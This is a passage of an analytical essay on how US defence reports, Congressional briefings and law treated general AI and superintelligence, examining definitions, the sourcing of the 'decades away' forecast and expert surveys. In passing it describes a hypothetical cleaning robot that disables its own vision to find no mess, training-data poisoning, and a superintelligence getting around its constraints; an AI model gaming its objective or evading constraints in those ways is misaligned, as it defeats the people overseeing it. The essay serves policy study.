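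Ilachinski was worried about commanders who expect too much of AI. At a meeting he attended, two academics with no experience of military operations told senior officers that an algorithm like Pluribus could easily be applied to military problems. Pluribus was a program from Carnegie Mellon University that had beaten five professional poker players in 2019. Poker resembles war in that players must decide with incomplete information against opponents who bluff. But to adapt such a program to war, Ilachinski pointed out, engineers would need suitable data, a much richer simulation and a way to handle far more possible situations and actions. He gave IBM's Watson as a precedent. After Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM set out to adapt it to medicine through nearly 50 research partnerships, and by 2020 most had produced nothing that could be sold. He also noted that programs with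 superhuman skill at Go floundered if someone added a single row to the board.

These were good reasons not to use a poker program to run a military campaign, but they are weaker support for a forecast about AGI, and other facts in the same summary count against that forecast. Ilachinski recalled that before AlphaGo's victory in 2016, most AI experts had believed no program would beat a top human Go player for another 15 to 20 years. He wrote that the pace of discovery was "accelerating exponentially". Yet he also advised the Pentagon to prepare for the possibility that deep learning had entered an era of diminishing returns, in which more computing power would bring only marginal gains. This slowdown did not happen. Although experts had just greatly underestimated the speed of progress in Go, he made no allowance for a similar error in his estimate for AGI.

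Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office responsible for bringing AI into use across the Defense Department. He had previously led Project Maven, which used image recognition to search drone footage. Employees at Google and Microsoft had protested against their companies' work for the department. In a speech on 27 March 2019, according to Nextgov's *DOD AI chief*, Shanahan complained of "grave misperceptions". He said some people assumed that the department kept "a free-will agent AGI" in a basement laboratory and that it was going to "roam indiscriminately across the battlefield", and he denied that the department had one.

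Shanahan's denial was entirely believable as a description of what the department was building. The projects he listed for his centre included predicting when equipment would need maintenance, helping with disaster relief and defending networks. But he gave AGI two properties that it need not have. A system could match people at every cognitive task without having free will in any philosophical sense or being allowed to roam a battlefield. The denial also didn't address the protesters' concern. According to Nextgov, the employees were worried about the ethics of technology that could make the armed forces more lethal, and Project Maven raised that concern with ordinary image recognition. Shanahan did respond to it elsewhere in the speech, where he promised legal, ethical and moral review and said that transparency mattered. Two weeks earlier, he had told a Senate subcommittee in writing that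 his centre was addressing "both short-term and long-term AI safety".

Fiction supplied many of the examples in these discussions. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, opened his preface to the CNAS primer with the 1927 film *Metropolis* and went on to *The Terminator*. He described enslavement and extermination by machines as two big concerns that science fiction often explored, and wanted more positive visions to balance them. A reader who met general AI only as HAL, the Terminator or a creature in a basement would find the idea easy to dismiss. None of these examples addresses Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which does not depend on malice, free will or a robot body.

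*Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, is the only one of these texts that compares superintelligence with other risks. It introduces a set of essays from a University of Pennsylvania colloquium and says that some of the biggest ways AI could affect international peace and security stem from trusting algorithms with choices that only people used to make, "not from superintelligence or 'killer robots'". For example, an enemy might poison a system's training data, operators might trust a flawed recommendation because a computer made it, and governments might misjudge what their rivals' systems can do. Because the claim covers only "some of the biggest" effects, a person who also fears superintelligence could agree with it. The introduction does not describe what superintelligence might do or how likely it is, so it gives no grounds for ranking it below the other risks.

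In her own essay for the roundtable, Mary Cummings was more sceptical about existing AI. She argued that programs had won at *Jeopardy!*, Go and chess because computers excel at searching a large set of known options, whereas war is full of uncertainty. She also argued that a country might gain as much by pretending to have advanced AI as by having it, because its rivals could then spend heavily on capabilities that may be out of reach. On that view, excessive belief in AI was a security risk, and calling current systems narrow helped to reduce that risk.

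The roundtable also shows how a qualification can disappear when writers repeat a claim. Horowitz and colleagues quoted the CNAS primer on AlphaZero's inability to carry learning from one game to another, then wrote that AI systems in general cannot transfer learning. Immediately after the quoted sentence, the primer describes DeepMind's 30-task system, which had transferred learning. Horowitz and colleagues left this out, although Horowitz had also co-written the primer.

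### Guides and definitions without the line

In April 2020, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center published *Understanding AI Technology*, a guide for managers, officers and executives that does not use the distinction between narrow and general AI. Gregory Allen, the centre's chief of strategy and communications, wrote it under his own name. He had also co-written the 2017 study that called an existential threat from general AI "speculative but plausible". Allen (2020) began with the definition in the Defense Department's AI strategy, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". He pointed out that this covers decades-old aircraft autopilots and missile guidance systems. The definition also has no upper limit, so it would include a machine that could do everything a person can.

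Allen divided AI systems by where their knowledge comes from. Programmers and chess grandmasters wrote the rules for Deep Blue by hand, whereas a machine learning system derives its rules from training data. Officers could use this distinction to assess a proposed project by asking how much data there is, whether people have labelled it, and whether it matches the place where the system will operate. A program that learned to find vehicles in satellite pictures of deserts would probably do worse over grassland or tundra. Allen thus gave officers the same warning that Scharre and Horowitz had attached to the word "narrow", without relying on that word.

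Allen mentioned human-level AI once, writing that a company that claims its product "uses AI" most likely means machine learning, which is "a far cry from" an autonomous intelligence that equals or exceeds human intellect "in all categories". He didn't estimate when such an intelligence might arrive, call it impossible or tell officers not to worry about it. He thanked Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House subcommittee, and John Launchbury, formerly of DARPA, who had briefed JASON, for comments on drafts. They knew the distinction between narrow and general AI well, so Allen probably left it out deliberately. But the guide doesn't discuss superintelligence either, and an officer who read only the guide would have learned less about the subject than a reader of the reports that explicitly excluded it.

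The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also defined AI without distinguishing narrow from general AI when it proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019. The Congressional Research Service quotes the board as defining AI as "a variety of information processing techniques and technologies used to perform a goal ..." and the means to reason in pursuit of that task. Although "task" is singular, the definition does not exclude a system that performs many tasks.

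The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, used this definition three years later in *Eye to Eye in AI* (Konaev and Nurkin, 2022). The report was meant to give policymakers and engineers a shared understanding of what AI is, and its chapter on definitions does not divide AI into narrow and general. Like JASON, Konaev and Nurkin noted that people raise the bar for "intelligent" whenever machines master something new, and they gave automated cheque readers as an example. They also warned that current systems are brittle, that adversaries can corrupt them, that their data may be hard to trace and that their outputs are hard to explain. A general system could have all of these faults, so the warnings apply to both narrow and general AI.

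These documents omitted the label "narrow", but it did fit the department's projects. Konaev and Nurkin cite a February 2022 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the AI that the Pentagon wanted for warfighting. Most of it was meant to recognise targets in surveillance data, recommend where to move troops or which weapon to use, or make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. Each of these is a specific job for a specific system, so someone describing that portfolio in 2022 could reasonably call it narrow, but the label described what the department had chosen to buy.

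### The definition in US law

On 12 December 2017 Representative John Delaney and six colleagues introduced H.R. 4625, the U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), which would have written the line into statute. The bill gave a five-part definition of AI and then defined narrow AI and artificial general intelligence separately. Narrow AI "addresses specific application areas", with the same four examples in the same order as the White House report of 2016. Artificial general intelligence was a "notional future" system, a phrase also taken from that report, whose cognitive, emotional and social behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's. Including emotional and social behaviour made the standard harder to meet than the report's. The U.S. Senate companion bill, S. 2217, used the same definitions.

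The sponsors did not want to exclude general AI. They proposed a federal committee with 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on the development of both narrow and general AI, and allowed it to revise the definitions. However, the committee's assigned topics were mostly current concerns such as competitiveness, jobs, education, bias and legal responsibility. They did not include how to keep a general system under control, and the Defense Department was not among the agencies with a guaranteed seat. Neither bill became law.

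Although briefings for Congress placed general AI many decades off, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology thought the research worth a hearing. They met on 26 June for *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) to learn the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and they planned to examine what kinds of research were under way to advance AGI.

Seven weeks later, on 13 August 2018, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 became law. Section 238 of the act, which deals with AI in the Defense Department, contains a definition in five parts that closely follow the five parts in H.R. 4625. It covers:

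- systems that perform tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities;
- systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks;
- techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals.

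The act does not include the separate definitions of narrow and general AI. When the Congressional Research Service revised its report in January 2019, it replaced its passage on the two bills with one on section 238 but kept its own paragraph on narrow and general AI. From then on, the report contained a legal definition that did not distinguish the two and, a few lines later, a statement that all existing AI was narrow. The act also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI within a year. In November 2020, 15 months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the US government still had no official definition.

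The breadth of section 238's definition of AI has drawbacks. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute and previously worked for the Navy, discussed it in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a 2026 commentary named after the law. He took the definition's five-part structure as a sign that the Defense Department had preferred comprehensiveness to precision. He thought it might cover ordinary automation and simple statistical models, which could encourage "AI washing", in which people label conventional software as AI to attract money or prestige. The definition also has no thresholds, so a program manager can't tell from it how much human oversight is "significant". But he expected the wording to cover new techniques as they appeared, which is valuable to a department that plans over several decades.

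Dalton also asked whether large language models fit comfortably into a definition that predates the current generation of them. They fit its wording, because a language model is a neural network that learns from data and solves tasks requiring human-like communication. General AI would fit just as well, because a machine that could do any cognitive work a person can would meet several of the five descriptions. The Pentagon officials whose responsibilities depended on section 238 therefore had authority over general AI from August 2018, in the same years that the department's advisers were writing that they covered only narrow AI.

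## Where did "decades away" come from?

Most people who read in a defence report that general AI was decades away saw no figures or named experts. The claim's best-documented source is a sentence on page 7 of the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report. In it, a White House subcommittee wrote that "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and that its parent committee agreed. In surveys that already existed, AI researchers had given a far wider range of dates than that sentence suggests.

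### Footnote 14

The subcommittee did not cite a survey for this consensus. In footnote 14, attached to the same sentence, it wrote that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". But 2030 was only 14 years away, so experts who expected AGI then disagreed with "at least decades". One could defend the sentence as a report of what most experts thought, but "consensus" is a strong word for that, and a reader who skipped the footnote would not have known that anyone dissented.

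The rest of the footnote explained why the subcommittee distrusted predictions that general AI would arrive soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early forecasts about machine translation were also far too optimistic. The subcommittee added that success at one task is no reason to expect a much broader range of abilities. These are fair points against short forecasts, but experts had also erred in the other direction. One page earlier, the subcommittee wrote that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised experts.

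In a later passage on monitoring AI, the subcommittee was much less confident about forecasting. It cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cited a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. This poor record is a reason to doubt late dates as well as early ones. It does little to support the claim in the cover letter, signed by President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

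In the same passage, the subcommittee mentioned a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. It called these predictions highly uncertain but wanted such surveys repeated often enough to track changes in opinion. It may have given more weight to the researchers it met at its workshops, who saw "no clear path toward General AI".

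Another possible source was a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which published its first report a month before the White House published its own. JASON relied on the same panel when it dismissed existential threats. The White House subcommittee cited it for the history of the field and as an example of a long-running forecasting project. The panel's report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, and a judgement about the period up to 2030 can't support a claim about later decades.

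### The citation in briefings for Congress

The Congressional Research Service took the claim from the White House report and stated it more strongly. The April 2018 edition of its report on AI and national security puts general AI "many decades" off and cites "Ibid., pp. 7-9" in footnote 5, where "Ibid." refers to the White House report cited in footnote 4. The citation is correct, since those pages contain the sentence about a consensus and footnote 14. But the Service's report changed "at least decades" to "many decades", attributed the view to experts in general rather than the private-sector expert community, and omitted the range that began in 2030.

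The reference was still correct in the Congressional Research Service's January and November 2019 editions of the report, where note 8 is the White House report and note 9 is the "Ibid." In the November 2020 edition, the Congressional Research Service inserted a note between the two, recommending the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's guide to readers who wanted to know more about machine learning. The "Ibid." became note 10 and, read literally, now cited pages 7 to 9 of the guide for the forecast. On those pages, Allen explained how machine learning differs from handwritten rules and why larger data sets and graphics processors had made it practical. He gave no date for general AI anywhere in the guide, and his one remark about human-level AI is on page 6.

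This clerical slip doesn't make the forecast false, but it does suggest that nobody went back to the source when updating the report. In 2018, the citation led to a passage saying that some experts expected AGI as early as 2030. By the end of 2020, it led to a passage about graphics processors. The evidence for "many decades", already thin in 2016, was by then four years old.

### What researchers expected

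*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the British researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. A quarter of them thought computers with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, while 17% chose 20 years. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 123 people answered a question about how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said more than 50 years, and another 50 said never.

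The survey the White House subcommittee mentioned was Müller and Bostrom's, from 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term AGI because of its associations and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for 50% was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean considerably. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching this level, and the median answer was 75%.

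The survey went to 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, but only about 10% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The invitation mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted people who already took the idea seriously. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conferences and only 29 were leading AI experts. He put the same definition to a much larger group of specialists, expecting them to be more cautious, and they were. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in AI and 2065 in robotics, so the choice of respondents moved the answer by about twenty years. Still, the 29 leading experts in the earlier survey had given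 2050 for a 50% chance and 2024 for a 10% chance, so the AGI enthusiasts were not the only ones who thought an early date possible.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, drew on a more uniform group. In May and June 2016 they invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. They also set a harder standard: machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 15 years. From these the researchers fitted a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that respondent *i* gave to such machines existing within *t* years, and then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

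*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The average forecast reached a 10% probability at 9 years (2025) and 50% at 45 years (2061). The curve is broad partly because individuals were unsure and partly because they disagreed.

Respondents' forecasts differed most by region. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected general AI in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. For China and the United States alone, the medians were 28 and 76 years. Seniority and citation counts made no noticeable difference, so it is hard to argue that one group simply knew more. The regional gap may help explain why "many decades" sounded uncontroversial in Washington. A defence analyst who telephoned a few American-trained researchers would probably have heard a similar estimate. Such analysts were often writing about competition with China, yet researchers trained there expected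 general AI in less than half the time.

### Wording and response rates

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents instead when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, compared with 45 years for machines that could do every task, and a 10% chance within 20 years, compared with 9. The dates should have been close, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. People also gave different forecasts when asked for the year in which an event would become 50% likely than when asked how likely it would be in a given year. The researchers found no clear guidance on which form of question is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

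About four in five of the people the survey team invited did not reply. That would distort the result if researchers with strong views were more likely to answer, so the team kept the survey short and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with 399 people who had ignored the invitation and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. A large bias from those characteristics is therefore unlikely, but respondents may still have held different opinions about AI from people of the same age and rank who didn't reply.

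The response rate fell further in later surveys. According to AI Impacts, the research group that runs them, the October 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 responses, or 15%, even though it offered participants a gift card or a charitable donation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a larger survey of AI researchers, covered by Nature's newsletter, had a response rate of 4%. The comparison shows that her method is better than usual in the field, but not whether it is good enough. Even if everyone replied, there would be a more basic problem. Researchers know their own systems well, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, none of them has a track record of predicting AGI.

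### From a range to a single word

"Decades" was still a fair summary of when most researchers expected general AI. In a survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that can do every or almost every human task. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS primer, also co-wrote that paper. In the 2022 repeat of the 2016 survey, the median was again 2060. While defence reports were calling general AI decades away, the date researchers gave for a 50% chance stayed about forty years off.

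| Survey | Conducted | Machines able to do | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, other wording | 2016 | every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2017 | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
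| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | every or almost every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

A median is a midpoint, but the White House subcommittee wrote "at least decades", which is a minimum. Someone who gives 2061 as the even-odds date thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI will arrive sooner. If "at least decades" means not within 20 years, as in the cover letter, a straight line between the 10% and 50% points of the 2016 survey gives a chance of about 22% that general AI would arrive too soon for the claim to hold. That survey was not yet public when the White House report came out, but the subcommittee did cite Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was less favourable to its claim. The same rough calculation with that survey's medians gives about 40% by 2036. Müller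 and Bostrom's standard was easier to meet than the subcommittee's "full range of cognitive tasks", and their respondents were keener on AGI than most. The true figure for the subcommittee's question was therefore presumably lower, but it would have had to be very much lower to justify "very unlikely".

The word "decades" also hides how much probability lies in the early years. Suppose two groups of experts both give 2061 as the even-odds date, but one gives general AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2025 and the other gives it 10%, as the 2016 respondents did. A reporter could truthfully write "decades away" about both forecasts, though a planner might treat them differently. "Decades" covers the 122 years of the other wording equally well. Because the word has no number in it, it doesn't change when the forecast does. The Hague Centre's researchers reported in 2017 that most experts expected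 general AI by the middle of the century, which at least gave readers a date that later surveys could overturn.

### Forecasts and events since 2022

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median fell from 2060 to 2047, after hardly changing for six years. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so a different mix of respondents may account for some of the shift. Müller and Bostrom had earlier observed that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever people make them, and 2047 was 24 years ahead.

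By 2025, forecasters were asking about nearer and more concrete events. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts expected large social effects by 2040, and the median member thought AI would prove comparable to a "technology of the century". The panel also estimated the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

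The dates by which the older surveys gave general AI a 10% chance, 2022 and 2025, have passed without general AI as those surveys defined it. That counts only slightly against them, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Grace and colleagues' definition is also extremely demanding, because "every task" includes physical work. Their respondents expected machines to match people at writing high-school essays by 2026, which language models managed several years early, and at surgery only by 2053. Footnote 14's warning against inferring broad ability from success at one task still applies to a machine that writes good essays. But the White House subcommittee's standard was the full range of cognitive tasks, which does not require physical work such as surgery. By that standard, AI in late 2026 is much closer to general AI than a reader in 2016 would have expected from "at least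 decades".

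## What can be said for leaving superintelligence out of a defence report?

"At least decades" looks like a poor forecast in late 2026, but people can decide reasonably on the evidence they have and still turn out wrong. Defence authors had limited time and expertise, and many of their readers had equipment to buy. These were good practical reasons for leaving superintelligence out, though there is a reply to each. The White House subcommittee of 2016 made the more ambitious argument that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified.

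### Practical reasons

A report has to answer the question its sponsor asked. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) study, which covered "Narrow AI not General AI", charted AI applications such as robot vacuum cleaners, spam filters and driverless vehicles by how much labelled data they had and how serious the consequences of an action were. A chapter on superintelligence would not have changed where any of these applications belonged on the chart, and engineers who understand sensor data have no special authority on superintelligence.

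This argument defends each report on its own, but not all of them together. If every office commissions a study of the systems it is about to buy, every team can answer its own question well and nobody will examine general AI. The fault then lies with the offices that set the questions. The argument also doesn't cover the JASON panel, which was asked to explain how recent advances might relate to "hypothesized future advances in AGI", or the White House subcommittee, whose subject was the whole of AI.

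Another argument for the omission is that the armed forces' plans did not depend on AGI, a machine that could match people at everything. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service listed military research on AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. Operations in Iraq and Syria already used algorithms meant to speed up target identification.

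But officials who think general AI is decades away will leave it out of their plans, so its absence from those plans is no evidence that it is unimportant. The JASON panel wrote that AI, and AGI too "if it were to advance significantly", mattered to the department so obviously that the point needed little explanation. The panel disagreed with the people it called uninformed mainly about whether AGI was advancing.

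Another reason was that the public, and some officers, confused real programmes with robots from films. JASON partly blamed the word "autonomy", which can mean free will or merely the ability to follow complicated rules without supervision. Northrop Grumman's X-47B, an experimental unmanned aircraft, could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. Samsung's SGR-A1, a robot sentry for the Korean demilitarised zone, could ask a person for a password and shoot if it did not recognise the reply. Neither could choose its own goals, and JASON insisted that such systems were not even a small step towards AGI. The sentry is more likely to mishear a civilian than to rebel.

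An author can't clear up the confusion between narrow and general AI, though, without explaining what general AI is. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, described how the confusion arises. Before computers, all intelligent creatures had some degree of general intelligence, so people naturally assume that a machine with world-class ability at Go could at least cope with driving a car. Bundy approved of setting superintelligence aside, but he thought that nobody could debate its dangers sensibly without understanding the difference between narrow and general AI. He criticised the White House subcommittee for not addressing the public's understanding of that difference.

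The best practical reason for leaving superintelligence out was that existing systems were already dangerous and officials had limited attention. The National Science and Technology Council's report describes a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although it had scored well in tests overall. A high average score can hide a rare but terrible error, and in a program that recognises targets such an error could kill someone. According to MIRI's account of his interview with *Wired*, President Obama had likewise directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security than about general AI. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) still described AI as an incremental development in a decades-long trend.

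Oren Etzioni, then director of the Allen Institute for AI, argued at the opening of the first White House workshop in 2016 that people had ample time to deal with AGI later and should concentrate on issues such as jobs and privacy (Conn, 2016, *The White House Considers the Future of AI*). When an audience member questioned him, he added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex.

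In the original argument, Etzioni assumed that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other, but Conn thought the two overlapped. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led an ethics panel at the AI company Lucid, told Conn, for example, that citizens have a right to know how a government using machine learning reached its decisions about them, and that researchers who learn to explain those decisions will also make later, more advanced systems easier to understand. If most near-term work helps with both problems, a government loses very little by leaving superintelligence out of its reports, which is almost exactly what the White House subcommittee claimed.

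### The same policies either way

The subcommittee said the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This argument is attractive because policymakers can act on it without first forecasting whether the fears will prove justified.

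The argument depends on several premises, which the subcommittee did not set out:

- The safety problems of existing systems are similar enough to those of much more capable ones that solving the former helps with the latter.
- Any measure that only a superintelligence would require can wait until there are signs that one is coming.
- Those signs will appear early enough, and officials will recognise them and act.
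- Both possibilities call for the same amount of effort, and not merely for the same kinds of activity.

There was good evidence that near-term and long-term safety problems were similar. The subcommittee quoted a long passage from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, which uses the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Google's sister company X, in a comment to the White House that MIRI reprinted, wanted researchers to solve these problems to make products better and safer. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed work on two of the same problems as preparation for long-term dangers: how to supervise a system when feedback is scarce, and how to stop it from exploiting the literal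 wording of its goal. A government could fund this research without deciding whether X or the institute had the better reason for it.

The similarity is weaker for testing. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the workshops that the most effective protection was to make a long list of possible bad outcomes and design tests for each. That suits a captioning program, whose makers can correct an error after somebody finds it. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in a written comment that people should not develop superintelligent machines by trial and error. He expected such a machine to get around its constraints in ways its designers would find creative, so a list of the failures they had imagined would not be enough. Scientists would need a theory that let them reason about the machine before they first switched it on, even for a test.

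Monitoring is useful on either view, because a sudden advance in AI matters to the economy and to rival armed forces even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Bill Hibbard, who had published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, thought the subcommittee had asked for far too little monitoring. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the subcommittee's remark that many people compared the promise of AI with that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and that underestimating AI had led the subcommittee to make weak recommendations on transparency.

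Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He thought Volkswagen, which hid its cheating on emissions tests in software protected as a trade secret, showed that even reputable companies could not simply be trusted. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, much as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The subcommittee had asked industry to keep the government informed. Both proposals are forms of monitoring, but they differ enormously in cost and intrusiveness. An official choosing between them has to judge how serious the danger is, which the subcommittee's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

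Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same paragraph. MIRI quoted it in full and welcomed the proposed research on longer-term capabilities. Bundy praised the subcommittee because it "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity, although the subcommittee had discussed them for several paragraphs and thought they deserved some attention. In his summary, the immediate actions "should be the same" whether or not the singularity occurs. He left out the word "almost" and the longer-term research, both of which MIRI had reason to like.

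*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, first appeared in 2016. It lists distinctive features of a transition to machine superintelligence and derives from them considerations that should carry more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy areas. This doesn't refute the subcommittee, which was writing about the near and medium term. But it does mean that long-term policy will diverge from near-term policy at some point, so somebody has to watch for when.

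Stix and Maas (2021) later made better use of the overlap in *Bridging the Gap*. They suggested that people worried about present AI and people worried about advanced AI should cooperate on policies they both want, without first agreeing on their reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it helps people settle an urgent practical matter despite a theoretical dispute they can't resolve soon. They saw the overlap as a reason for both groups to take part, rather than a reason to give superintelligence little influence over policy, as the White House subcommittee had. They also thought the opportunity was limited in time, because public perceptions and commercial interests would harden and make AI policy more difficult to change.

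### Preparations that take a long time

Obama's remarks to *Wired* show how much the argument relies on early warning. He saw some sense in having benchmarks that would show general intelligence was coming. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out". That is reasonable if the warning lasts longer than the preparation takes. In *'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that in the older debate, people who thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years wanted to start preparing at once. They wanted to work on safety research, an international consensus about which systems were too dangerous to build, and protecting leading companies from theft, which they argued could take years or decades.

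The history of arms control suggests how long an agreement on superintelligence might take. Stix and Maas describe how the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic weapons, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems formed a community, persuaded important US officials and built links with Soviet scientists. The treaty limiting those systems followed in 1972. An agreement on superintelligence might also be easier to reach early, while neither rival knows which will lead. Each then has reason to accept limits, or to promise to share the benefits, in case it loses. A country already well ahead has less to gain from such a bargain. If the fears about superintelligence are unfounded, however, years of negotiation would be largely wasted, so the right policy does depend on whether they are justified.

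The security a company needs also depends on what its system can do. A company that sells translation software needs ordinary protection for its trade secrets, whereas a company whose system could change the balance of power has to keep out foreign intelligence services, which is slow and expensive. The subcommittee recommended only "sound cybersecurity controls" for AI applications in general. It also reported that the organisers of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an August 2016 competition between programs that found and patched software flaws, had afterwards published all the code the programs produced. That was sensible for tools of limited ability, and it let other researchers learn from them. It would be much riskier with a system that could break into almost any network.

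The subcommittee called for steady growth in public and private spending on AI research. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. If superintelligence is a real danger, the subcommittee's recommendation might even need to be reversed, because spending that speeds up general progress also leaves less time to prepare, unless safety research speeds up as well.

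The philosopher Toby Ord, who took the danger seriously, made the best case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of self-improving AI safer and then find that the risk lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. This is a strong argument against writing detailed rules in 2016 for a machine that nobody could yet describe.

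But Ord thought that choosing a direction, training people and attracting more of them to the subject could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits accumulate. He also thought some research might have to be done in successive stages, though he was less sure how much this mattered. On his reasoning, a defence ministry in 2016 should have postponed the detailed rules but trained a few specialists and made somebody responsible for following the subject, which would have cost very little. The White House subcommittee's plan to monitor milestones was a step in this direction, but a defence report that merely set general AI aside gave its readers no reason to make such preparations.

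### An illustration: the life of a bomber

Defence ministries routinely plan several decades ahead. The last B-52 bomber left the factory in 1962, and the US Air Force still flies the type. The US Navy designed its Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for 42 years. A technology that is "decades away" can therefore arrive well within the life of a weapon ordered now.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It uses the same straight line as before, between the 10% and 50% points of Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, at 9 and 45 years. For *t* years after 2016, the chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people is:

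*P*(*t*) = 10% + (*t* − 9) × 40% / 36

The chance rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The table also includes the same calculation for the survey's other wording, which covers every occupation and has its two points at 20 and 122 years.

| Years after 2016 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 10% |
| 30 | 33% | 14% |
| 40 | 44% | 18% |

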